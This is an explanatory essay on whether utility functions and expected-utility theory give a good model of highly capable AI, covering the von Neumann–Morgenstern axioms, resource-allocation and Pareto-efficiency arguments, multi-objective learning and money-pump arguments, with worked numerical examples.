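# Do Utility Functions Describe How Highly Capable AI Will Pursue Goals and Use Resources?

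## What a utility function is and what the claim about AI says

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. An agent is anything that makes choices, whether a person, a company or a computer program. Economists developed utility functions to reason about trade-offs between scarce things, and they later became central to decision theory, the study of how agents choose or ought to choose. Some AI theorists think a utility function also gives a reasonable first description of any very capable AI that pursues goals, even if no such function is stored inside the AI. *Utility Functions*, a guide for people who theorise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), opens by suggesting that the mathematics economists spent a long time building for hyper-rational people might suit future superintelligences very well.

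The numbers in a utility function record a ranking of outcomes, whether or not anyone approves of that ranking. They don't have to stand for money, pleasure or self-interest. A utility function can describe the preferences of someone who would rather give to charity than buy a lavish dinner, or of a parent who would die to save a child, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

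### A shopper with ten pounds

Suppose a shopper has £10 and buys only pastries, which cost £2 each, and apples, which cost £1 each. The following numbers describe the shopper's preferences.

| | Extra utility from this pastry | The same, per pound spent | Extra utility from this apple (also per pound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| 2nd | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 3rd | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 4th | 8 | 4 | 6 |
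| 5th | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 6th | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best basket is three pastries and four apples, with a total utility of 78. The last pastry in it adds 12 for £2 and the last apple adds 6 for £1, so both bring 6 per pound. To see why the two figures match, start from a worse basket, four pastries and two apples. The fourth pastry adds 8. If the shopper puts it back and buys two more apples with the £2, those add 7 + 6 = 13. As long as a pound does more in one place than in another, moving money raises the total, and the shopper runs out of such moves when the last pound spent on each good adds the same amount:

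MU(pastries) ÷ price of a pastry = MU(apples) ÷ price of an apple

MU stands for marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good. (When goods come in lumps the equality usually holds only roughly. The numbers above make it exact.)

The same numbers also give an exchange rate, which is how much of one thing an agent will give up for a little more of another. At the best basket, a pastry is worth two apples to the shopper, the same rate the shop offers. A shopper who valued the next pastry at three apples would buy more pastries and fewer apples until the next pastry was worth only two. Any efficient division of a limited budget implies such exchange rates, which is one reason to expect something like a utility function in an AI with limited resources.

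The balanced basket depends on the falling numbers in each column, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. If every pastry added 20 and every apple 9, however many the shopper already had, pastries would always be a better use of each pound, and the shopper would buy five of them and no apples. People seldom shop like that, but an AI might. *Utility Functions* includes always-increasing marginal utility among the features that an AGI could have but economists rarely study. So to predict whether an agent will spread its resources or put them all into one thing, we need to know the shape of its utility function, not just that it has one.

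Diminishing marginal utility goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, but the theory of consumer demand advanced rapidly in the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras all used utility to explain prices. According to History of Economic Thought's *History of Utility-based Theory*, only Walras explicitly derived demand from utility. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?* summarises the usual account, in which these founders treated utility as a measurable quantity. Economists from Vilfredo Pareto, around 1900, to John Hicks, in 1939, then dropped that idea and used utility numbers only to rank options.

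The shopper's choice depends only on how the baskets rank. Squaring every basket's total utility turns 78 into 6,084 and its nearest competitors, 75 and 73, into 5,625 and 5,329. The ranking stays the same, so the shopper buys the same basket.

### Adding risk

A ranking of outcomes is not enough when the shopper, or anyone else, has to choose without knowing what will happen. Bernoulli's example was a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, which pays 10,000 on average. A rich man can sensibly buy it for 9,000 but a pauper can't, so they can't both be deciding by average winnings. Bernoulli proposed averaging the utilities of the winnings instead.

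That average is the expected utility of an option: the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes it as

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s, a)

where *a* is an act, the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in a state (how strongly the agent believes in it, as a probability), and U(s, a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

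In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk with a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 8, 4 and 2 instead, their order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it would have 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. Under risk, the size of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities matters as well as their order.

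This was a problem for economists who had just given up on measuring differences in utility. Moscati writes in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that few economists supported expected utility by the early 1940s, and that it regained support only after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it from preferences alone in 1944.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

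Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities come as given. Write A ≻ B when the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B when the agent either prefers A or is indifferent between the two. Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Bales sets out the four axioms, or conditions on preference, in roughly this form:

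- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences don't run in circles.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. An agent will give up a middling B for a good enough chance of A, and will stick with B if the risk of C is high enough.
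- Independence: if A ≻ B, then for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third possibility into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

Continuity is the axiom people tend to balk at. Many say they would not accept even a tiny chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

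The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

where L(ω) is the probability that L gives to outcome ω. The agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The proof constructs the function from the agent's preferences. It assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, the axioms guarantee some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst. That p is the outcome's utility. The independence axiom lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing the agent's ranking. Every lottery then reduces to a single overall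 chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers lotteries with a higher chance.

An agent's preferences determine its utility function except for the scale and zero point. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Replacing *u* with *au + b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*, represents the same preferences, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. So "twice as much utility" means nothing on its own. Utilities also cannot be compared between agents, so if one agent assigns an outcome 10 and another assigns it 5, that is no evidence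 that the first cares more about it.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities from an agent's preferences between acts whose results depend on facts the agent doesn't know. For example, an agent counts as thinking rain more likely than snow if it would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its scale and zero point.

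Neither theorem restricts what an outcome can be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to AI agents and suggests treating whole trajectories as outcomes. A trajectory is everything that happens from an agent's first step to its last. The agent then chooses a policy, which is a rule (possibly random) for what to do next given what it has observed. An expected-utility maximiser follows a policy whose trajectories it judges to have the highest expected utility.

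### How strong the claim about AI is

The theorem is an if-and-only-if statement, and it does not establish whether any actual person or machine satisfies the axioms. To draw a conclusion about AI, one must also argue that capable systems will satisfy them, or come close. One well-known argument uses money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. People mean quite different things by "AI will maximise expected utility," so the claim has to be made clear before the arguments for it can be weighed.

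They may mean that the AI will be an explicit maximiser, a system that stores a utility function and computes with it to make choices. The essay *AGI will have learnt utility functions* gives AIXI, a theoretical design, as the classic example. AIXI's utility function is fixed and entirely separate from its planner, so in principle one could replace the function without changing the planner. This is a claim about mechanism, so examining the system's internals could confirm or refute it. Finding a reward function in the training process wouldn't confirm it because, as Levine notes, trained systems often do not adopt the reward as their own goal.

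Or they may mean only that the AI will be an as-if maximiser, meaning that its choices will match those of an expected-utility maximiser, whatever happens inside it. The theorem can establish this kind of conclusion but not, by itself, the stronger one, because a utility function can represent an agent that doesn't have one in any deeper sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a sharper form of this worry, that the same agent can also be represented as having incoherent beliefs and failing to maximise expected utility. Bales works with the as-if claim and holds that, for predicting a system, it makes no difference whether the system really is a maximiser or only behaves like one. That seems right if the match holds in every situation. In practice, an observer has seen only some of a system's choices, and whether the rest will also match depends partly on how the system works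 inside.

The most modest reading is that the AI will be close enough to an expected-utility maximiser for a first-pass model, a simplified description used to make initial predictions and expected to be wrong in detail. Limits on computing power are a good reason to weaken the claim this far. Levine sees a serious drawback in the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power, which lets an agent update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of trajectories. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps already faces 10^20 sequences of actions. Bales discusses an argument that this rules out as-if maximisers too, since a system that always chose as if it had done the calculation would have solved an intractable problem. He replies that a system can describe the world coarsely enough to make the calculation feasible, or use shortcuts that come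 near the right answer, and that expected utility would then be a good though imperfect model of it. The model might also be close only in the situations the system is most likely to meet.

Each of these readings also needs a stated level of capability. Bales counts a system as an AGI if it can do creative, scientific, economic, political and military thinking at a level even roughly comparable to humans. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes two hypotheses. One is that the first AGI will behave as if maximising some utility function, and the other is that systems well beyond human level will do so more and more as their capabilities grow. Humans are fairly goal-directed and still break the axioms, so a system of about human ability might break them to a similar degree. Someone who accepts this could reject the first hypothesis and still expect a far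 more capable system to come much closer to satisfying the axioms.

These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. If researchers examined an AI's internals and found no stored utility function, that would refute the explicit claim about that system but not the first-pass claim. An AGI-level system that occasionally reverses its preferences is not, strictly, an as-if maximiser, but its lapses are weak evidence about what a much stronger system would do.

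### What a first-pass model has to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes three uses of expected utility: as a norm for how people should decide, as a description of how they do decide, and as a way to predict their choices without getting the psychology right. The first-pass claim about AI is predictive, so it should be judged by how well it predicts. A good predictive model predicts behaviour that nobody used to build it, does better than simple alternatives, and fails in ways that people know about in advance.

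Suppose an economist worked out the shopper's table of utilities from purchases made at the old prices, and the price of a pastry then rises to £3. The table predicts two pastries and four apples, a basket the economist has never seen the shopper buy. Even if the shopper buys it, the correct prediction gives no reason to prefer the utility function to a much cruder rule, that the shopper always spends 60% of the money on pastries and 40% on apples, as before. That rule predicts the same basket. The utility function can be more useful when the two predictions differ, as they would in a sale that cuts pastries to £1. The crude rule then predicts six pastries, while the table predicts four or five (the two baskets tie), because a sixth adds nothing.

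For AI, Levine compares the utility maximiser with a less crude rival, the active predictor, a model from theoretical neuroscience. This agent has a goal distribution instead of a utility function. The distribution gives high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive, and the agent acts to make its observations unsurprising by that standard. For example, a creature whose goal distribution gives almost all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. This part of the model is equivalent to expected-utility maximisation, with the logarithm of the goal probability as the utility. But the model also has a second term, which rewards the agent directly for observations that reduce its uncertainty. A utility maximiser values information only for the better choices it allows, unless its utility function happens to include knowing things.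 The active predictor may therefore give up something small to learn a fact it can't use, when a utility maximiser without such a preference would not.

Bales doubts that we should look for a single true model of AGI, and would use expected utility alongside game theory, looser ideas of goal-directedness and prediction-based models like this one. That fits the first-pass reading well. It also means a supporter only has to show that utility functions add something the other approaches miss, not that they beat every alternative everywhere.

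Economists have used a model of this sort for decades. Expected utility helps explain why the rich man buys Bernoulli's ticket and the pauper doesn't, but it also wrongly predicts many real-life choices. The best-known failure is the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people take the chance of $2,500.

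No utility function fits both choices. The first requires

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400) + 0.01 u(0)

and taking 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.01 u(0). The second choice requires exactly the reverse. The axiom that gives way is independence, since the two problems differ only in what happens in the 66% of cases where the choice makes no difference to the prize.

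Theorists still argue over whether people who choose this way are irrational, but that hardly matters for prediction. The 1% chance of getting nothing puts people off when they could have $2,400 for certain, but the same extra 1% bothers them much less when they will probably get nothing anyway. An economist who knows this can still use expected utility for most purposes and be wary of it when one option is certain.

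## The case from limited resources

One of the better arguments that capable AI will resemble an expected-utility maximiser starts from scarcity. An agent with several uses for a limited budget must give up some of one thing to get more of another. If it does this without waste, its choices imply consistent exchange rates between those things, and these rates make up much of a utility function.

### The hospital administrator

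Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the best-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He borrows a character from a psychology experiment of 2000, a hospital administrator named Robert who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most people in the experiment were angry at Robert for even considering the question, which seems to put a price on a child's life. But better equipment saves lives too. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, including these:

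| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |

Suppose Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and doesn't care about money. If he pays for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, he could switch and save 29 more people for the same $1,000,000. Once he has made every switch of this kind, he will have taken the options that cost less than some amount per life, say $500,000, and refused those that cost more. An observer can describe him as buying lives at up to $500,000 each, even though a dollar matters to him only for the lives it could save elsewhere.

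Robert need not have any such figure in mind. He might refuse on principle to put a price on a life, and move money around until he can't see how to save anyone else. His choices may also fit more than one figure. If he funds every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, with no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. So the argument supports the as-if claim but doesn't settle whether the agent is an explicit maximiser.

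The rule is also less exact when options are large and indivisible. A programme that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs $2,000 per life, but Robert can't afford it. If he has $4 million left, he can't fund a $5 million option that saves 15 people and may instead fund a $4 million option that saves eight.

Robert might not value all lives equally. Perhaps he would let five 70-year-olds die to save one 10-year-old. He then has no single count to maximise, but he can still waste money. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a trader called Alice, who starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. If she likes apples at all, she is worse off, however much she values oranges. Similarly, if Robert trades old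 lives for young ones at different rates in different wards, he could usually rearrange the budget to save more people in one age group and no fewer in the other.

### One exchange rate everywhere

Suppose an AI runs a company with two plants, each making widgets and gadgets. If plant 1 makes one widget fewer, it can make three more gadgets. Plant 2 can swap one for one. The AI could then make these two changes together:

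| | Widgets | Gadgets |
|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | −1 | +3 |
| Plant 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Company | 0 | +2 |

The company gets two extra gadgets and just as many widgets. This is an improvement however the AI values widgets relative to gadgets, as long as it wants more gadgets. As plant 1 shifts toward gadgets, each widget it gives up will usually yield fewer of them, and as plant 2 shifts toward widgets, each widget it adds will usually mean giving up more gadgets. The gains stop when the two rates are equal, perhaps at two gadgets per widget. An efficient producer therefore trades widgets for gadgets at the same rate at every plant that can still shift production in both directions.

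The last condition matters because a plant that has stopped making widgets has none left to give up. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, works through the same argument with orchards in *Framing Practicum* and notes that no gain is possible if the two sites already have the same rate or if one has specialised completely. If plant 1 makes only gadgets, plant 2, which still makes both, sets the company's rate at one gadget per widget, even though plant 1's own rate is still three.

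With more goods, consistency makes the description much shorter. A hundred goods form 4,950 pairs, and an inefficient company might trade each pair at a different rate in each plant. If all the rates agree, 99 numbers are enough, one for each good's value relative to the hundredth. We can then give every good a value in a common unit, called utility, whose scale is arbitrary.

Some AI theorists expect consistent trade-offs to matter more as tasks grow. Multiplying two large numbers requires no such trade-offs, but a space exploration programme has to trade fuel against payload, launch dates against testing, and money against all of them, across thousands of decisions. If its engineers save weight on the antenna at a cost of $50,000 per kilogram when they could save it on the fuel tank for $5,000, the programme is wasting money. A utility function over the parts of the world that the programme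 affects is an efficient way to keep all these trade-offs consistent. However, the argument applies only to the trade-offs that a task involves. An AI that proves theorems has to divide its time efficiently between approaches, but doing so doesn't give it a rate at which to trade forests for factories.

Finding the efficient arrangement itself takes a lot of resources. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but adds that a powerful AI may waste resources only in ways that humans can't spot, in which case it will still look consistent to us. That seems right, and it helps with prediction, since an observer who can't find a better plan can't guess where the AI will fall short. But the observer still doesn't learn how much of one thing the AI would give up for another.

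### Balancing the parts of a system

An AI also has to divide resources within itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro calls the rule for doing so the resource balance principle, and Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, derives it for two programs that share a fixed amount of space. A program with more space can usually run faster, for example by storing answers that it would otherwise have to compute again. The extra speed tends to diminish as the space grows. If the total space is S and the first program gets s of it, the total running time is

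T₁(s) + T₂(S − s)

and, at the best split, a little more space would speed up either program by the same amount. In symbols, T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s).

For example, suppose the programs share 30 megabytes. If the first gets s megabytes, they take 100/s and 400/(30 − s) seconds respectively. An even split gives a total of about 33.3 seconds. The best split gives 10 megabytes to the first program and 20 to the second, for a total of 30 seconds. At that point, another megabyte would save either program about one second. This is the shopper's rule of equal marginal utility per pound, applied to megabytes.

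Omohundro applies the principle to processors, memory, network bandwidth, time spent proving theorems, and thinking in general. A system can think about what to do and about how long to think, but at some point acting has a higher expected utility than more thought. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), from another talk that year, extends the principle to memories. A system should keep full memories that could one day save it, such as those of an encounter with a tiger, and compress or forget experiences that are unlikely to help with later decisions. Omohundro predicts that rebalancing its parts will be one of the first things a self-improving AI does.

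In the hospital example, Yudkowsky starts with efficient choices and derives something like a utility function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) instead takes the utility function as given and derives the rule that efficient choices make marginal contributions to expected utility equal. The rule is therefore a prediction of the model, not independent evidence for it.

A further problem is that an agent's parts can be well balanced without the balance reflecting the agent's own goals. Omohundro's own examples include the sizes of the heart and lungs. If enlarging the heart would help the body more than enlarging the lungs by the same amount, the body would do better with a bigger heart and smaller lungs. *Framing Practicum* gives the example of a car whose engineers might allow a noisier air conditioner because it is cheaper, then spend part of the saving on quietening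 the engine, making the car both cheaper and quieter overall. A well-designed car reflects consistent exchange rates between noise and cost, but these come from the preferences of its designers, or of the buyers they had in mind, and the car itself has no goals. Training could likewise make an AI's parts work together efficiently without giving the AI goals that match the trade-offs among them. To learn about the AI's goals, we have to look at how it uses resources that it controls, as experiments with AI agents that manage budgets do.

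### The general result and its limits

The two-plant argument is a special case of a more general result. Call the set of output combinations that an agent could produce its feasible set. The set is convex if, whenever two combinations are in it, every mixture between them is too. If a company could make 10 widgets or 10 gadgets, for instance, it could also make five of each. An allocation is Pareto-efficient when no other available one gives more of something valued without giving less of something else valued. If the feasible set is convex and the allocation y* is Pareto-efficient, there are weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that

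λ₁y₁* + … + λₙyₙ* ≥ λ₁y₁ + … + λₙyₙ

for every feasible allocation y. In words, an efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum of the outputs.

With two outputs, we can see why by plotting the feasible set and the region of points with more of both outputs than y*. The two sets don't overlap, because y* is efficient. Both are convex, so a straight line through y* can separate them. The slope of that line gives the exchange rate.

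*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) treats this result as well known and examines edge cases, including efficient allocations that need a weight of zero. Suppose a company can make any amounts of widgets and gadgets, w and g, with w² + g² ≤ 100, and it makes 10 widgets and no gadgets. This is efficient, since making any gadgets would mean making fewer widgets. But making 9.95 widgets instead would let it make almost a whole gadget, so the company would make some gadgets if it gave them even a tiny positive weight, and its choice is therefore consistent only with giving them a weight of zero.

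Maximising a weighted sum can also allow waste when one of the weights is zero. A company that gives gadgets no weight, for example, can throw them away without lowering its total. Che and colleagues avoid this by having the agent maximise one weighted sum, then use another to choose among the ties, and continue until a final round in which every output has positive weight. They prove that an allocation in a closed convex set is Pareto-efficient exactly when some such sequence selects it. An AI that put safety absolutely first and used speed only to break ties could therefore be Pareto-efficient, even though it would violate the continuity axiom and no finite exchange rate between safety and speed would describe its choices.

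Dropping convexity causes a bigger problem, because an undominated option may then maximize no weighted sum. Suppose an AI values two things and has only three options, which yield (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The middle option is undominated, since each of the others gives less of something. With positive weights *a* and *b*, the three options score 10*a*, 4*a* + 4*b* and 10*b*. The larger of 10*a* and 10*b* is at least 5*a* + 5*b*, which is more than 4*a* + 4*b*, so no weighted sum selects (4, 4). An agent that multiplies the two amounts gets 0, 16 and 0, so it selects (4, 4).

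The product is also a utility function, so an AI that picks (4, 4) can still be a utility maximiser, though one with no constant exchange rate between the two things. In very small trades, an agent that follows the product rule and has (4, 4) values the two things about equally, while one with (8, 2) would give up nearly four times as much of the first thing as it gained of the second. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses using the logarithm of such a product, which ranks options in the same way, to reach efficient choices that weighted sums miss.

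Engineers run into this problem when they train systems on several objectives at once. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) used a game in which a submarine looks for treasure. Farther treasures are worth more, but every step carries a penalty, and each treasure is an efficient choice if the submarine takes the shortest route to it. The researchers trained agents with 11 pairs of weights, using both a weighted sum and a rule based on the distance from an ideal outcome. In this game and a second one, the methods favoured certain kinds of solution and often lost good ones found during training. So even a non-linear rule, which can in principle select options like (4, 4), may fail to find them in practice.

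Sometimes there is little to trade off. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a method for improving harnesses, the software that surrounds an AI model and turns it into a working agent, on two objectives. In the early rounds of one search, the choice was between two harnesses, each better than the other on one objective, but by the last round a single harness was best on both. Any positive weights on the two objectives would favor that harness, so choosing it doesn't show how much of one objective the chooser would give up for the other.

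### Tossing a coin

An AI facing the three lumpy options could toss a fair coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10). On average it would get (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both counts. Randomising fills in the gaps between the options and makes the set of possible averages convex. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) relies on this to conclude that, when random policies are acceptable, mixing the policies that weighted sums select is enough to achieve every efficient trade-off in expected results.

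But no single toss yields (5, 5), because the AI always ends up with 10 of one thing and none of the other. If its utility is the product of the two amounts, every toss is worth 0 to it, and it would rather have (4, 4). *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the utility of the average outcome, which is 25 here, from the average utility of individual outcomes, which is 0. A company that edits large numbers of videos every day can sensibly care about average speed and power use, while a patient who will have a treatment once cares about how that one treatment turns out. When utility is a weighted sum, both calculations give the same answer.

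Expected-utility theory averages the utilities of outcomes, so the coin helps an expected-utility maximiser only if what it values depends on the average amounts in the right way. An AI with 1,000 similar jobs can choose each extreme 500 times and actually get an average of five of each thing per job. If it cares about the totals, its options are nearly convex, and exchange rates should describe it well. An AI that has to decide once where to build a power station can't average over repeated choices.

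An agent may also care about totals over several periods at once. Mertens and colleagues describe a company that schedules three workers to handle toxic substances. A schedule could keep everyone's average exposure low over many months and still give one worker a dangerous dose in a single day. A responsible employer has to consider daily, monthly and long-term doses together, and a single exchange rate between average doses would leave out most of this information.

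### What one allocation reveals

Even when the options are convex, observing one efficient choice by an AI reveals only its exchange rates near that choice. Suppose the AI in charge of the company that can make any amounts with w² + g² ≤ 100 chooses six widgets and eight gadgets. At that point, making one more widget means making about three quarters of a gadget fewer. All three utility functions below lead to this choice, but they give different predictions if new machinery later lets the company make any amounts with w + g ≤ 14.

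| Utility function | Original choice (widgets, gadgets) | Choice with the new machinery |
|---|---|---|
| 3w + 4g | 6, 8 | 0, 14 |
| w⁹ × g¹⁶ | 6, 8 | about 5, 9 |
| The smaller of 4w and 3g | 6, 8 | 6, 8 |

An AI with the first function stops making widgets altogether, while an AI with the last one doesn't change its production at all. Anyone who measured the original exchange rate and assumed it was permanent would be badly wrong about two of the three.

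Observing more choices under different conditions would narrow the possible explanations. Economists use Afriat's theorem to check whether a utility function could account for a set of purchases at different prices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes the theorem as one basis for testing the consistency of language models, but warns that consistency does not restrict which objective accounts for the behaviour. A model with goals that nobody wants could therefore pass every such test.

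Exchange rates also don't have to stay the same over time, because efficiency requires equal rates only between uses that resources can move between. Suppose the AI gives up three gadgets for a widget in January but only one in February. If the company can store both products, it could have made fewer widgets in January and more in February, and had the same number of widgets and more gadgets. If it can't store them, nothing was wasted, and the AI may have changed its mind about what widgets are worth.

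The exchange rates may also belong to a group of agents rather than to any one of them. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives each agent its own objective and defines the group as coordinated when its joint choice is Pareto-efficient. A weighted sum of these objectives can then describe what the group does, though no member has that sum as its goal.

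### From weights to probabilities

The same mathematics that gives weights to goods can also produce probabilities if we treat success in each possible state of the world as a separate good. The weights behave like probabilities when they add up to one. For the walker deciding about an umbrella, the utilities in rain and in dry weather were (5, 5) with it and (0, 10) without it, so neither option dominates the other. With weights that add up to one, a walker who takes the umbrella acts as if rain has a weight of at least one half, and a walker who leaves it acts as if rain has a weight of at most one half.

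This is the basic idea of Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky says is the real argument behind his informal examples. As Yudkowsky summarises it, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting probabilities or does strictly worse than a rule that matches it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given, whereas here they are derived from the agent's choices. But Wald's theorem assumes numbers for how well things go in each state, so it doesn't show that an agent must have them. EJT claims more broadly, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that no theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies if they can't be represented as expected-utility maximisers.

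### What the argument takes for granted

Supporters can make the case more carefully by defining preference in terms of resources. On this definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it will spend resources to get from Y to X, and it fails to be an expected-utility maximiser if it could have reached the same result with fewer resources in every case. This gives the claim some content even though, as critics point out, some utility function fits any behaviour. An agent that spends resources only to end up where it started has wasted them by this standard. The standard applies even to a bacterium swimming towards food, since its energy is limited.

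Supporters concede that this reading rests on substantial assumptions. There must be resources that the agent can spend on what it wants. Like Robert with dollars, the agent need not value these resources for their own sake, but it must not care much about how it uses them. If Robert thought it wrong to take money from a dying child's treatment, whatever else the money could do, then his refusal to move the $1,000,000 would not be waste by his own standards. Many people think something like this, and developers may well train AI systems to share such scruples. The model can include them by counting how money is spent as part of the outcome, but dollars are then no longer a neutral measure of everything else.

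The argument also assumes that the agent has no internal state that affects its choices. A bookmaker who changes the odds after hearing private news about a horse has wasted nothing, but to someone who hasn't heard the news, the bookmaker's preferences seem to have shifted for no reason. An AI agent with a long memory or private information could look inconsistent in the same way. Internal state can also hold several competing goals, and even an idealised financial market in which no free gains remain does not in general behave like a single expected-utility maximiser.

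In the examples so far, the resources are chosen in advance, such as dollars, apples or megabytes. One proposal for a better theorem would derive them. It starts with an agent that makes decisions in many settings, where what happens in one affects the others only through a few summary quantities. Those quantities are the resources. For example, an AI might be writing software for one client and running a chemistry experiment for another. Each job involves thousands of details, but the chemistry may depend on the software only through the money and computing time left over. The less of these the AI uses on the software, the more options it has for the experiment. How it divides them shows how much it will give up in one job to do better in the other.

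No one has yet turned this proposal into a theorem, but it suggests that exchange rates should be most useful when an AI's decisions affect one another mainly through money, time or computing power. If the software's design also determines which experiments make sense, the amounts of these resources left over no longer summarise how the decisions are connected. An observer who knows only what the AI would give up for an hour of computing will then predict much less of what it does.

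## Whether exploitation and selection push AI systems toward expected utility

The argument from scarcity starts with an agent that wants to spend a budget well. A second argument starts with someone who wants to take the agent's money. Bales reconstructs it from the work of Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and it has two main premises:

- Exploitability: for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
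- Avoidance: an AGI will not accept such trades.

If both are true, an AGI satisfies all four axioms, and the theorem implies that it chooses as if maximising expected utility. Whether knowing this would help predict its behaviour is a separate question. Other debates about AI also depend on this conclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that many arguments for expecting AI to seek power assume that it will optimise its goals in something like this sense.

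### A money pump for cyclic preferences

Suppose an AI prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay one cent to swap an item for one it prefers. No utility function fits these preferences, because the banana's utility would have to be higher than the apple's, the carrot's higher than the banana's, and the apple's higher than the carrot's. A trader can exploit these preferences.

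| Trade | The AI now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | $1.00 |
| Pays 1 cent to swap the apple for a banana | Banana | $0.99 |
| Pays 1 cent to swap the banana for a carrot | Carrot | $0.98 |
| Pays 1 cent to swap the carrot for an apple | Apple | $0.97 |

The AI has its apple back and has lost three cents. After 33 laps it has an apple and one cent.

An AI with circular preferences can lose money even without meeting a trader. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's example of a person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who will waste a lot of money on taxis between them.

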